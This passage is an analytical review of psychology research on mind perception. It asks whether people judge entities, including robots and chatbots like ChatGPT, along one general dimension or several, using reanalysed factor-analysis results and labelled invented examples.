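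Most of the rules for keeping components give the same answer for both sets of data:

| Rule | 2007 survey | The four later studies |
|---|---|---|
| Explain at least 70% of the variance | 1 component | 1 component |
| Broken stick | 1 component | 1 component |
| Comparison with shuffled ratings | 1 component, almost certainly | 1 component |
| Eigenvalue above 1 | 2 components | 1 component |

Only the eigenvalue-above-1 rule gives different answers, and much of that difference comes from the length of the lists. In 2007, the second component explained 8 percent of the variance in ratings of 18 capacities, which gave it an eigenvalue of 1.46. The same share would give an eigenvalue of only 0.73 with nine capacities and 0.49 with six. A contrast between agency and experience could therefore explain the same share of the variance in both sets of ratings but pass the rule only in the set with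 more capacities. In Study 2a, a second component could have had an eigenvalue above 1 only if it captured nearly all the variance left by the first.

Tzelios, Williams and Bliss-Moreau forced the ratings into two factors in *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract with the same total of 270 participants. The second factor had an eigenvalue below 1, and the two-factor model fitted poorly. They concluded that the usual two-dimensional approach may be inappropriate for a broad range of entities. But with six capacities, an eigenvalue just below 1 would be almost 17 percent of the variance, about twice the second component's share in the 2007 survey. An eigenvalue below 1 therefore does not show that the second dimension was weaker than in 2007.

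The abstract also contains the best evidence that the second factor was more than noise. The two forced factors roughly matched agency and experience, and random error would be no more likely to produce that split than any other. The match is only suggestive, because six capacities can be split into two groups of three in just ten ways, so the match could be chance.

The two teams' data are compatible, since both have one very large component and signs of a small contrast between agency and experience. The teams disagree about whether to keep the contrast. Gray and colleagues kept it because it met their criterion, distinguished God from an infant and helped to account for moral judgments. Tzelios and colleagues dropped it because their tests did not support it, and warned that researchers who assume several dimensions in advance may find them even when one would describe the ratings best.

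That warning is reasonable, but counting components can't show whether the small one is real. A better check would be to repeat the analysis with different students and see whether the small component contrasts the same capacities each time. Tzelios and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could do this.

A large first component also doesn't guarantee that one scale describes every pair of capacities well. If four capacities ranked the entities identically, while hunger and self-control each correlated at 0.71 with those four and at zero with each other, the first component would still account for 83.3 percent of the variance, about the same as in Study 2a. Real ratings are unlikely to be this extreme, but hunger and self-control were the most weakly related pair in the 2007 data. Predicting one from the other requires their actual correlation.

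### Objects at the bottom of the scale

Tzelios and colleagues used the ratings from Study 3 to place all 43 entities on a single scale. A chair ranked lowest, with a rock and then a dead person just above it. An adult human ranked highest, just above "you" and a teenager. Counting from the bottom, Siri was sixth, between a fertilized human egg and a virus, and Google was ninth, between bacteria and a tree.

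The middle of the scale is harder to interpret. God and the United Nations ranked just below a cockroach, and a murderer just below a human infant. God and the infant had opposite profiles of agency and experience in the 2007 study, so entities that rank close together may have similar totals for different reasons.

Entities at the two ends of the scale can make the first component large, however people rate the entities in between. People presumably say that a chair has no memory, morality, hunger or fear. Each such entity raises the correlations between all the capacities because it is rated low on every one.

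The size of the effect can be calculated. Suppose that a proportion q of the entities get the lowest possible rating on two capacities. The other entities average d points higher on both, with a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ among themselves. Across all the entities, the two capacities then correlate at

(ρs² + qd²) / (s² + qd²).

The next table uses invented values. The entities that seem to have some mind average 5 on the seven-point scale, so d is 4. Their standard deviation is 1.5, and the correlation between two capacities among these entities is 0.3. The last column gives the first-component share if every pair of six capacities has these values.

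| Entities with the lowest rating on everything | Correlation across all entities | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.71 | 76% |
| 30% | 0.78 | 81% |

When 30 percent of the entities get the lowest rating on every capacity, the share is similar to those in the four studies even if the capacities are only weakly related among the other entities. The 12 lowest entities in Study 3 made up 28 percent of its list. They were the chair, rock, dead person, cyclone, fertilized egg, Siri, virus, bacteria, Google, tree, nature and braindead person. Not all of them would have received the lowest rating on every capacity, so the real effect is probably smaller than in the table.

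Tzelios and colleagues see the breadth of their list as a strength, since it reflects the variety of entities in the world. People do treat chairs and rocks as mindless, so the higher correlations are not a mistake, but they mainly reflect whether an entity seems to have a mind at all. The case for two dimensions is about differences among entities that seem to have some kind of mind, and these differences affect the share less when the list includes many objects. There is also no natural population of entities from which to draw a representative sample, so researchers have to choose the mix, and equal numbers of humans, animals and other things are a sensible choice.

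The first component can be large even without objects such as chairs or rocks. The 2007 list had none, and only the dead woman and perhaps the robot played a similar role. But it included several healthy people, who would be rated high on most capacities, and a group with high ratings raises the correlations between capacities just as a group with low ratings does.

Tzelios and colleagues cite one study that included no objects. Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao collected ratings of 36 animals on 40 capacities and found two factors. One grouped emotive traits such as guilt and shame, but also imagination, and the other grouped cognitive traits such as intelligence and problem-solving. The result is consistent with an effect of including objects, but the much longer list of capacities could also explain it.

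A more direct test would be to repeat the 2022 analysis without the entities that score near the bottom on everything. Dropping all 14 non-animals would remove too many, because it would also exclude God, the United Nations and the other institutions, which are the most likely to seem capable of planning or morality but not of feeling hunger or pain.

### Averages, students and short lists

Every student rated every entity on every capacity, so the researchers could have analyzed each student's ratings separately. Instead, they followed earlier studies and averaged the ratings across students before applying the nine tests. They used individual ratings to place the entities on the scale, but only after settling on one dimension.

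Averaging ratings can considerably raise the first component's share of the variance. Suppose six capacities all correlate at 0.8 in the averaged ratings, so the share is 83 percent. If disagreements between individuals add a quarter to each capacity's variance and are uncorrelated across capacities, the correlation in the individual ratings is 0.64 and the share is 70 percent. The tests by Tzelios and colleagues apply to the average student, though they conclude that a single dimension best captures "the way that individuals conceptualize mind."

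The students were mostly women aged 19 or 20, and most were White or North East Asian. The researchers call for more varied samples. They also say that their statistical methods look for a suitable number of dimensions to describe the data at hand and don't model the underlying psychology.

A later appraisal, the HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025), treats the four studies as a questionnaire for research on human–robot interaction and scores them at 62 percent, with eight of 13 criteria met. Among other things, it criticizes them for reporting no measure of reliability and for having fewer than ten participants per item at the start.

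The missing reliability figure matters little for the averaged ratings, because six capacities with an average correlation of about 0.8 would have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.96. The criticism of sample size is more relevant, but recruiting more students would not fully solve the problem, because each row of averaged ratings is an entity. Study 3 had 26 students per capacity but only about seven entities per capacity, and Study 1 had between four and five.

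Tzelios and colleagues list the small number of capacities as a limitation, since a longer list might change the result. They used only six because that already meant at least 240 ratings per student in one laboratory session. They propose having their entities rated on the longer lists of capacities from other studies, over several sessions. With 43 entities and 40 capacities, each student would give 1,720 ratings. Researchers who use long lists have usually kept the number of ratings down by asking each person about only one or two entities.

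## Studies in which each person judges one entity

When each person judges only one entity, a survey of 40 capacities takes about three minutes. The design also changes the question from whether entities rank in the same order on joy as on pain to whether people who attribute more joy to their entity also attribute more pain to it.

### Body, heart and mind

Weisman and colleagues ran four surveys of American adults in the winter of 2015–16. Participants saw a photograph with a short label, such as "a beetle," and rated 40 capacities from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). In Study 1, 405 people judged either a beetle or a robot, and Study 2 repeated this with 406 others. In Study 3, 200 people judged both side by side. The researchers chose the beetle and the robot because people disagree about them, whereas nearly everyone would credit an adult human with all 40 capacities,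 which would leave no differences to analyze.

Study 4 covered 21 entities, including a stapler, a car, a microbe, a fish, a dog and an adult human. Each of the 431 participants judged one entity, so each entity had about 20 raters.

All four studies gave the same three factors:

- **Body:** hunger, pain, tiredness and fear, together with free will
- **Heart:** embarrassment, pride and guilt, together with telling right from wrong and self-restraint
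- **Mind:** seeing, hearing and remembering, together with making choices and working toward a goal

Each factor combines capacities that the 2007 framework separates. In that framework, seeing is a form of experience and remembering is a form of agency, but people who attributed one to an entity tended to attribute the other to it too. The researchers had not expected free will to be in the same factor as hunger and pain. They suspect that participants took the term to mean starting one's own movements.

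### Reading the percentages

After rotation, the body factor accounted for 36 to 40 percent of the variance, the heart factor for 26 to 31 percent and the mind factor for 16 to 20 percent. These figures suggest three dimensions of broadly similar importance, but they can't be compared with the 2007 survey's 88 and 8 percent, which were calculated before rotation.

The published shares also come from a solution with 13 factors and seem to be fractions of the variance that those 13 explained. The three-factor loadings account for less of the variance. In Study 4, for example, their squares add up to 74 percent of all the variance, while the published shares total 88 percent. The table gives the shares for the three factors in order, with the last two rows calculated from the published loadings.

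| | Study 1: beetle or robot | Study 4: 21 entities |
|---|---|---|
| As published, after rotation | 36%, 31%, 18% | 39%, 29%, 20% |
| Share of all variance, after rotation | 25%, 24%, 13% | 31%, 25%, 18% |
| Share of all variance, before rotation | 41%, 13%, 8% | 61%, 8%, 5% |

Before rotation, each study has one large factor. In Study 4, 39 of the 40 capacities load on it at about 0.65 or higher, and the other, doing computations, loads at about 0.2. In Study 1, the largest factor is much less general. Remembering, recognizing someone and detecting sounds load on it at only about 0.2, and doing computations loads negatively.

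The two studies used the same questions and rating scale, so the choice of entities probably explains most of the gap between 41 and 61 percent. The stapler and the car in Study 4 would raise the correlations between all the capacities, and the chair and the rock would do the same in Tzelios and colleagues' data.

Averaging across raters also increases the first component's share of the variance before rotation, by an amount that depends on the number of raters. For example, suppose that 40 capacities would all correlate at 0.9 across entities if disagreements between raters were completely averaged out, and that these disagreements double the variance of each individual rating and are unrelated from one capacity to the next. The individual ratings then correlate at 0.45, and the first component's share is 46 percent. Averaging the same ratings across 20 raters per entity raises the correlation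 to 0.86 and the share to 86 percent.

Although the 61 percent in Study 4 is lower than the roughly 80 to 85 percent that Tzelios and colleagues found, it is therefore not evidence of a weaker general dimension. It is close to the 62 percent for the averaged comparisons of 13 characters on the same 40 capacities, but this may be a coincidence, because using individual ratings should lower the share and including a stapler and a car should raise it.

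In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) asked 301 American adults to rate newborns, nine-month-olds and five-year-olds on 60 capacities. The largest of their four factors, cognition and control, accounted for 38 percent of the variance that the four factors captured but 27 percent of the total variance. The number of factors depended on the method used to choose it. Parallel analysis suggested four, the rule from the 2017 studies suggested two, and a criterion that penalizes complex models suggested eight. The number of factors alone, such as the two that *Investigating the Dimensions of Mind Perception* found among 181 people, therefore reveals little about the strength of any general dimension.

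### Thirty-six wild animals

A survey of animals alone can show whether the large first factor depends on including people and objects. In *Into the Animal Mind*, Callahan, Satterfield and Zhao (2021) asked 2,342 Americans to each rate one of 36 wild species, such as the African elephant or the earthworm, on 40 capacities, using a scale from 0 to 10.

After rotation, the emotive factor, which includes guilt and shame, explained 27 percent of the variance, and the cognitive factor, which includes problem-solving, explained 25 percent. The paper also lists eigenvalues of 19.44 for emotive traits and 2.49 for cognitive traits, or 49 and 6 percent of the variance in 40 capacities. These must be from before rotation, but the paper attaches them to the rotated factors, as the 2007 paper did. This makes emotive traits seem to matter almost eight times as much as cognitive ones, although the two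 rotated factors explain nearly equal shares of the variance.

The first unrotated factor is therefore about eight times the size of the second, even though the survey included no objects, machines or humans. The published loadings imply that a rater's average score for the emotive capacities would correlate with their average score for the cognitive ones at a little over 0.7.

Averaging strengthens the relationship further, with mean emotive and cognitive scores correlating at 0.93 across the six animal groups in the survey. Six points are very few, however, and a single scale would miss the difference between the invertebrates' rankings on the two sets of traits. Invertebrates, which included the octopus, the honey bee and the leaf-cutter ant, ranked third on cognitive traits, behind mammals and birds, but were level with fish at the bottom on emotive traits.

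The survey is a poor test of whether Americans also see a separate body factor in animals. Callahan and colleagues generally left out basic emotions such as fear and anger because all vertebrates are thought to have them. Half of the 40 capacities also loaded below 0.6 on both factors, so the two labels describe only part of what participants rated.

### Does averaging hide how people connect capacities?

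Weisman and colleagues argue that similar average rankings for joy and pain don't show that people connect the two. This is a good objection to treating a single dimension found in averaged ratings as the way an individual thinks about minds, but it doesn't undermine the more modest claim that entities differ mainly in how much mind people attribute to them overall.

Their own method only partly solves the problem, because the pooled ratings also reflect what people believe about the differences between beetles and robots. In Study 1, "doing computations" loaded at −0.73 on the body factor, and its implied correlation with hunger was about −0.7. Participants could have produced this correlation just by believing that robots compute and beetles eat, even if they didn't think hunger interferes with computation. In Study 4, where most of the entities were neither robots nor insects, the implied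 correlation was only about −0.15.

The correlation between pain and working toward a goal depends in the same way on which entities people rate. It was about 0.1 in Study 1 and 0.44 in Study 4, compared with 0.83 for pain and planning in the 2007 averages.

When the researchers analyzed the beetle and robot ratings separately, the most reliable result was that people distinguished emotional experiences from perceptual ones. People who credited a robot with sight, for example, did not necessarily credit it with feelings. This result supports the claim that people's views of the same entity differ along more than one dimension, and supports it better than the pooled factors do.

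Bögemann, Harris and Nestler (2025), in *A question of perspective*, surveyed samples of 157 and 150 people and used the same data to look separately for dimensions in the differences between entities and between raters. In both samples, the entities differed along two dimensions resembling agency and experience, while the raters differed along three resembling body, heart and mind. The rater dimensions were related to people's demographics, personality and spiritual beliefs, and depended on which entities people were judging.

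This explains much of the disagreement between the 2007 survey, which averaged over raters, and the 2017 studies, which did not. It doesn't settle whether entities differ along two dimensions or only one, as Tzelios and colleagues concluded.

### When everyone rates the same target

If every participant rates the same entity, differences between entities can't affect the correlations. Willard and McNamara (2019), in *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, asked 388 North Americans and 291 Fijians to rate "most people" on 18 capacities based on the 2007 list. The North Americans were university students in Canada and adults in the United States. The Fijians were either Indigenous (iTaukei) or of Indian descent (Indo-Fijian).

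Neither group's ratings formed a single dimension. The North American ratings had two factors, agency and experience. In the Fijian ratings, agency split into two factors, one for planning and thinking and another for awareness, understanding others' feelings and knowing right from wrong.

The two parts of agency correlated at 0.73 among the American adults, 0.53 among the Canadian students, 0.34 among the Indo-Fijians and 0.06 among the iTaukei. In iTaukei communities, people consider it intrusive to discuss what others are thinking, and the researchers think culture shapes how people conceive of minds. A simpler possible explanation is that many of the Fijian participants were unfamiliar with rating scales and answered inconsistently, which would weaken the correlations. Also, only 77 participants were iTaukei.

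The wording of the questions also limits what these ratings can show about mind attribution. Participants judged, for example, how good most people are at remembering things. Such answers partly express an opinion of human nature. Someone who thinks people are hot-tempered may also think they have poor self-control, without attributing more or less mind to them than other raters do.

The same participants also rated God in comparison with most people. The North Americans' ratings again had a structure of agency and experience, but eight capacities, including thinking, memory and self-control, loaded on agency much more strongly for God (0.81 to 0.92) than for people (0.45 to 0.66). This may be because more than half of the North Americans were not religious. If believers rate God high on all eight capacities and nonbelievers don't, ratings of the eight will be correlated. Disagreement about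 whether an entity has a mind, or even exists, can produce a strong general dimension across raters, just as including a stapler can produce one across entities.

The Fijian ratings of God had yet another structure. Agency remained one factor, but experience split into two, with embarrassment, anger and hope in one and hunger, fear and the desire for possessions in the other. So the same people's ratings of the same capacities had different structures for two targets.

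*Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, a study by researchers in Tokyo, analyzed ratings of a club, the club's members, a company and the company's members separately. Scree plots suggested two factors for the club and for the company, but three for each set of members.

### Malle's three dimensions

In Study 1 of Malle's series, 160 students at an American university each rated one of 16 agents on 28 capacities. The agents included a human adult, a rabbit, a chimpanzee, a city council, a large company and "the most advanced robot in 2050." Students judged statements such as "can feel joy" on an eight-point scale from "Definitely NOT true" to "Definitely true." After exclusions, 148 students remained, or about nine per agent. Malle analyzed all the ratings together, so the results also mix differences between agents with differences between raters.

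Parallel analysis suggested three components:

| Component | Examples of capacities | Share after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral and Mental Regulation | Values, obligations, shame, deliberating, choosing | 25.1% |
| Affect | Hunger, pain, taste, anger, joy | 22.7% |
| Reality Interaction | Perceiving, knowing, remembering, communicating | 15.6% |

The shares add up to 63.4 percent, although the paper gives the total as 67.3. On their own, we can learn very little from them about a general dimension, because rotated shares of this size are compatible with a first unrotated component that explains anywhere from 25 to 63 percent of the variance.

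Malle sees a broad match between his factors and those of Weisman and colleagues: Affect corresponds to body, Moral and Mental Regulation to heart, and Reality Interaction to mind. But he disputes their labels, because almost half of the strongest "body" capacities are basic emotions such as fear and anger, and "heart" includes moral judgment and self-restraint. Both sets of studies separate perceiving and remembering from moral capacities. The 2007 survey could hardly have found this separation because it had no questions about perception.

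The correlations between the dimensions are more informative than their shares of the variance. Malle estimated them with an oblique rotation, which, unlike varimax, allows dimensions to correlate. Moral and Mental Regulation correlated with Reality Interaction at 0.42 and with Affect at 0.21, and Affect correlated with Reality Interaction at 0.18. In two later studies that also asked what various agents can do, the highest correlation was about 0.3. The three dimensions are therefore far from interchangeable but may have something in common.

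Some of Malle's choices would have made a general dimension harder to find. He left out consciousness, personality and embarrassment because they had not clearly belonged to either dimension in the 2007 survey. Consciousness correlated almost perfectly with the largest unrotated component in that survey, so it would be worth keeping when looking for a general dimension. In the later studies, he removed capacities that loaded weakly or on several dimensions, and the correlation between Moral and Mental Regulation and Reality Interaction fell, for example from 0.30 to 0.26.

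He also excluded ten students whose ratings all fell within one point of each other. Such answers often come from people who aren't paying attention, and Callahan and colleagues likewise removed anyone who gave the same answer to every question. But a student who sincerely credits an adult human with every mental capacity would also give nearly identical ratings. Excluding only ten students probably had a small effect.

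### How to test for a general factor

Perceived mind could have both a general dimension and several narrower ones. Affect and Reality Interaction, for example, could be distinct while both depend partly on how much mind a person sees in an entity overall. Researchers can test this with a hierarchical model, in which a general factor explains why the narrower dimensions correlate.

In the simplest version, the correlation between two dimensions equals the product of their loadings on the general factor. Malle's three correlations therefore give three equations:

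- Affect × Moral and Mental Regulation = 0.21
- Affect × Reality Interaction = 0.18
- Moral and Mental Regulation × Reality Interaction = 0.42

Solving for the loadings on the general factor gives 0.30 for Affect, 0.70 for Moral and Mental Regulation and 0.60 for Reality Interaction. The squares of these loadings show that the general factor would explain 9 percent of the variance in Affect, 49 percent in Moral and Mental Regulation and 36 percent in Reality Interaction. If there were only one dimension, all three figures would be close to 100 percent. The general factor would mostly reflect what the two dimensions about thinking and acting have in common, and ratings of hunger or pain would hardly depend on it.

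That calculation is only a rough guide. The analyst decides how strongly the dimensions can correlate in an oblique rotation, and capacities that load on several dimensions can hide some of what the dimensions share. The choice of agents also affects the correlations, because a company and a city council may seem able to deliberate but not to feel pain. Three correlations also can't test the model, because with three equations and three unknowns it usually fits perfectly whether or not a general factor exists. The ratings of infants and young children would allow a test, because their four factors give six correlations to explain with four loadings, so the model could fail.

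A bifactor model is more flexible. Each capacity loads directly on the general factor and on one specific factor, and these factors are normally uncorrelated. A person's rating of an entity's pain would then have three parts: how much mind they see in the entity overall, how much bodily feeling they see in it beyond that, and whatever is peculiar to pain. The balance between the general and specific factors can differ from one capacity to the next, so consciousness might depend almost entirely on the general factor while hunger depends mainly on a specific one. The analyst can then calculate the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain. A share near 100 percent would favor a single dimension, and a share near 50 percent would mean that the specific factors together explain about as much as the general one.

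No published study appears to have fitted either model to mind ratings. The large unrotated factors in the surveys of 21 entities and 36 animals are not a substitute, because an unrotated first factor accounts for as much variance as possible, including some that a bifactor model would assign to specific factors.

A good fit for a bifactor model would not be enough to establish a general factor, because a flexible model can also fit data that a different process produced. In research on mental illness, hundreds of studies have proposed a general "p factor" behind all disorders. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues observe that most of the support comes from how well bifactor models fit the data. Weak specific factors would also be ambiguous. Petras, in a dissertation on bifactor models, finds that weak specific factors are common in practice and argues that the usual design of psychological questionnaires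 makes them likely.

To find out how individuals connect capacities, researchers would need to fit the model to differences between people who rate the same entity. Studies of a single AI system already have this design. Even then, a general factor might reflect a habit of choosing high numbers. Researchers could check for this habit by adding questions unrelated to mind, such as how heavy or shiny the entity is. If people with high scores on the general factor also gave higher ratings on these questions, at least part of the factor would be unrelated to perceived mind.

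## Ratings of robots, chatbots and other AI systems

The surveys that compared many entities included very few machines. The 2007 list had the robot Kismet, and the 2022 list had Siri and perhaps Google. If people readily credit machines with planning but not with pain, a list with more machines should produce a weaker general dimension.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States about 26 entities, more than half of them AI systems:

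- **14 AI systems:** the chatbots ChatGPT, Replika (for companionship) and Wysa (for mental health), the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, the image generator DALL-E, a task-performing program called AgentGPT, the game players AlphaZero and Cicero, a Tesla Full Self-Driving car, and four robots, namely the vacuum cleaner Roomba, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the humanoid Sophia and the robot puppy Jennie
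- **12 others:** an adult human, a toddler, a chimpanzee, a cat, a chicken, a crab, an ant, a corporation, a river, a hard drive, a rock and a plate

Each participant rated 13 of the entities, chosen at random, so each entity had about 490 raters. Participants saw each entity's name, a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered on scales from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). The agency score was the average of the answers to two questions, one about making plans and working toward goals and the other about self-control. The experience score was the average of the answers to a question about pain and one about pleasure.

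| | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, AI systems | Jennie, 21.85 | Cicero, 39.42 |
| Agency, all entities | Rock, 4.01 | Adult human, 93.72 |
| Experience, AI systems | Roomba, 4.86 | Jennie, 16.87 |
| Experience, all entities | Plate, 3.64 | Adult human, 96.93 |

Jennie came last among the AI systems in agency and first in experience, which a single scale can't represent. But the descriptions may have produced some of this reversal. Participants read that Jennie offers companionship and emotional support and makes realistic facial expressions. They also read that Cicero negotiates and deceives to compete with the best human players of the strategy game Diplomacy. Many had probably never heard of either, so they had little other information.

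Cicero and the toddler make a better comparison. Their agency ratings did not differ significantly, but participants rated the toddler's experience very high and Cicero's very low. If scores followed a straight line from an inanimate object (about 4 on both agency and experience) to an adult human, Cicero's agency would predict an experience score of about 41. Its actual score was below Jennie's 16.87. Jennie fits the line fairly well, since an agency score of 21.85 predicts an experience score of about 22.

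### How strongly do the two scores correlate?

The article gives means only for the extremes and plots the others, so calculating an exact correlation would require the researchers' dataset. But the written results allow some rough estimates.

The ratings for each kind of entity are summarized in words. For example, the corporation was high in agency and low in experience, and animals were moderate to high in agency and moderate to very high in experience. If "very low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 5, ranges are scored at their midpoints, and the toddler counts as moderate in agency, the correlation between agency and experience is about 0.84 for the 12 entities that are not AI systems and 0.77 for all 26. With two scores, the first principal component then explains 92 and 89 percent of the variance, respectively. This coding ignores differences within each kind of entity, so the second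 decimal place means little, but including the AI systems seems to lower the correlation only modestly.

The researchers report which of the 14 AI systems differed significantly from each other, which gives approximate rankings for agency and experience. The two rankings correlate at about 0.2, but this depends heavily on one robot puppy, Jennie. Without Jennie, the correlation is about 0.5. If systems whose experience ratings were not clearly different are treated as tied, the correlation falls to about 0 with Jennie and 0.35 without.

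A weak correlation among machines is also poor evidence against a single dimension, because the machines are so alike. Their agency scores cover less than 18 points, about a fifth of the range for all 26 entities. When a group has only a fraction u of the full spread in agency, and the scatter around the line stays the same, a correlation of r in the full set shrinks to

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the expected correlation among the machines is 0.38. A relationship that is very strong across rocks, animals and people would therefore look weak among the machines even if they fit it just as well. A weak correlation is less informative than the fact that most of the machines are rated lower on experience than their agency ratings would predict.

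The correlation between agency and experience may differ in other sets of machines. *Mind the Robot!* (Jacobs, Gazzaz and Kingstone, 2022) reports ratings of 24 humans, robots, objects and animals. Among the eight real AI systems, the humanoid robots Sophia and Atlas ranked highest, while Roomba had the least experience and Beam, a video screen on wheels, had the least agency. A human-like body may raise both scores. Researchers at TU Berlin have since had 300 people rate pictures of 251 robots on agency and experience, with 30 ratings per robot. A correlation across that many robots would be much more stable than one across 14 systems, although the ratings cover only what people infer from a robot's appearance.

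### An invented example

This example uses invented scores to show how including machines changes the correlation between agency and experience. Each entity has an agency score followed by an experience score.

| Entity | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 30 | 30 |
| Dog | 50 | 75 |
| Chimpanzee | 65 | 80 |
| Adult human | 95 | 95 |
| Machine A | 40 | 5 |
| Machine B | 55 | 5 |
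| Machine C | 50 | 10 |

The correlation and the first-component share depend on which rows the analyst includes:

| Entities included | Correlation | First-component share |
|---|---|---|
| The first five | 0.96 | 98% |
| All eight | 0.72 | 86% |
| The three machines | 0.19 | 59% |

For the first five entities, the best-fitting straight line predicts an experience score of 63 for an entity with an agency score of 55. Machine B's experience score is 5. Yet adding the machines barely changes the numerator of the correlation formula, the sum of the products of the two scores' deviations from their means, which goes from 5,435 to 5,413. The machines' agency scores are close to the average, so they contribute almost nothing to that sum, however low their experience scores are. But the sum of squared deviations in experience rises from 6,270 to 10,850, and none of the added variance is related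 to agency.

The first component's share falls only from 98 to 86 percent, even though the line now fits Machine B poorly. An analyst who keeps components until they explain 70 percent of the variance would still keep only one. With five copies of each machine, so that machines outnumber everything else three to one, the share is still 79 percent and the correlation is 0.58.

The estimated drop for the ratings by Ladak and colleagues was smaller than in this example for two reasons. Their AI systems had lower agency ratings than the invented machines, so they were closer to the rocks and plates at the bottom of the line. Their other entities also included two that fit the line poorly, the corporation and the toddler, which lowered the correlation before any machine was added.

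### One factor or four?

Ladak and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how closely the correlations implied by a model match the observed ones when researchers specify in advance which questions belong to which factor. They used all eight of their questions, two each on agency, experience, moral agency (being able to act rightly or wrongly) and moral patiency (being something that others can treat rightly or wrongly). They found strong support for a model with four factors and only weak support for models with one or two.

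This is evidence against a single factor behind both mind and morality, but it doesn't test whether mind alone has one dimension. Participants rated the river very low on both agency and experience but high on moral patiency, presumably because they value rivers without thinking that rivers have minds. Entities like this would make a one-factor model of the eight questions fit poorly even if agency and experience were perfectly correlated.

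The choice of questions also made a single factor unlikely to fit best. The reported Cronbach's alpha for the two experience questions is 0.97, which implies a correlation of about 0.94 between pain and pleasure. The alpha of 0.83 for agency implies a correlation of about 0.71 between planning and self-control. If one factor explained all four ratings, and the two questions in each pair reflected it equally well, planning would have to correlate with pain at √(0.94 × 0.71), or about 0.82. If the real correlation were 0.75, planning ratings would still predict pain ratings well, but with more than 12,000 ratings a statistical test would easily detect the shortfall and treat it as evidence against a single factor.

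A model with separate factors can also fit best when those factors are strongly correlated, because the method normally allows them to correlate. The correlation between the agency and experience factors would therefore be better evidence about a general dimension than the number of factors in the best-fitting model. A cleaner comparison would leave out the four moral questions.

### Twenty mental states of one chatbot

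Surveys of a single system avoid the problem of choosing a mix of entities. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) surveyed 410 US adults about ChatGPT in July and August 2024 for *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, a study of how readily people take the chatbot's advice. Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten mental states classed as "intelligence," such as knowing, planning and memory, and ten classed as "experience," such as happiness, guilt and hope.

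A principal component analysis gave two main components. The first explained 45.30 percent of the variance and had high loadings for happiness, enjoyment and similar feelings. The second explained 18.79 percent and had high loadings for memory, deciding and knowing. Whether or not these figures were calculated after rotation, the largest unrotated component must account for between 45 and 64 percent, because rotation only spreads variance out. That is a substantial general component, but well below the 80 to 85 percent that Tzelios and colleagues found in averaged ratings of many entities.

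ChatGPT's average rating was 59.39 for intelligence and 12.25 for experience. This 47-point gap bears on the number of dimensions only when we compare ChatGPT with other entities, such as a toddler, that are rated higher on experience than on intelligence. Among ratings of ChatGPT alone, the two scores could still correlate perfectly if everyone rated its intelligence exactly 47 points above its experience.

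The correlation between the two scores can be recovered from the test that the researchers used to compare the averages. The t value of 39.28 equals the mean difference divided by its standard error. With 410 people, the differences between each person's two scores must therefore have had a standard deviation of about 24.3. The standard deviations of the scores themselves were 24.99 for intelligence and 19.06 for experience. For any two scores, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances minus 2r times the product of their standard deviations, so

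24.3² = 24.99² + 19.06² − 2r(24.99)(19.06),

which gives r = 0.42.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent also tended to credit it with more feeling, but one score accounted for only about 17 percent of the variance in the other. Some of that overlap may come from a habit of choosing high or low numbers, since every question used the same slider-like scale. A single dimension is therefore a weak description of how individuals judge a chatbot. Many people who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly thought it felt almost nothing.

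Participants also rated how clearly ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and their answers followed the experience score much more closely than the intelligence score. In the 2007 survey, consciousness fell halfway between the two groups of capacities. The wording probably explains some of this difference, since the 2024 question asked about "conscious experiences," which may make people think of feelings before they think of being awake and aware.

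### Earlier studies of robots

Two earlier studies of robots used the 2007 list of capacities. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) had 48 Japanese participants play a game for money against a woman, a small robot and a computer, and then rate each opponent. They reported two factors: Experience, which explained 43 percent of the variance, and Agency, which explained 19 percent. The factors' eigenvalues, 9.59 and 2.12, correspond to 53 and 12 percent of the variance in 18 capacities, so the published percentages seem to have been calculated after rotation.

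The robot had the highest average Agency score and the woman the highest average Experience score. Opponents with higher average Agency scores tended to have lower average Experience scores, yet the first factor in the pooled ratings still explained half the variance. Much of that factor probably came from participants who rated an opponent high or low on nearly everything. The scores may exaggerate the contrast between opponents, because pain and fear had small negative loadings on Agency, so high ratings of the woman's ability to feel them could have slightly lowered her Agency score. The same problem affected the Japanese ratings that Takahashi and colleagues collected.

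Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, described a robot named George to 429 people and then to another 677. Within each group, participants read different accounts of the robot's emotional abilities and how it was treated. The first group's ratings produced three components: experience, agency, and a mixture of morality and understanding emotions. The second group's ratings produced only experience and agency. The researchers then forced the first group's ratings into two components and used two for both groups.

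They also averaged all 18 ratings into one overall mind score, which had an alpha of 0.94 in both experiments. With 18 capacities, an average correlation of about 0.47 is enough to produce an alpha that high, and correlations of that size can easily occur with a second component, which the researchers found in the same ratings. The high alpha therefore doesn't show that perceived mind is a single dimension.

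### When ratings pile up at the bottom

Many people give AI systems the lowest possible rating on questions about feeling. In the ChatGPT survey, 43 percent chose 1 out of 100 for consciousness. The experience ratings averaged 12.25 with a standard deviation of 19.06, so the average was little more than half a standard deviation above the bottom of the scale. The ratings must therefore be very lopsided, with most people near the bottom and a minority much higher.

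A rating scale can't record differences below its lowest point. Two people might both give a chatbot the lowest rating, 1, for its ability to feel pain, even though one finds the idea absurd and the other almost chose 2. If the second person also thinks the chatbot is smarter than the first does, the ratings will miss part of the relationship between perceived intelligence and perceived feeling.

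The next table shows how much is lost if people's underlying impressions of a chatbot's agency and experience follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, and everyone below a certain point on experience has to give the lowest rating. The numbers are invented, except for the 43 percent, which matches the consciousness ratings.

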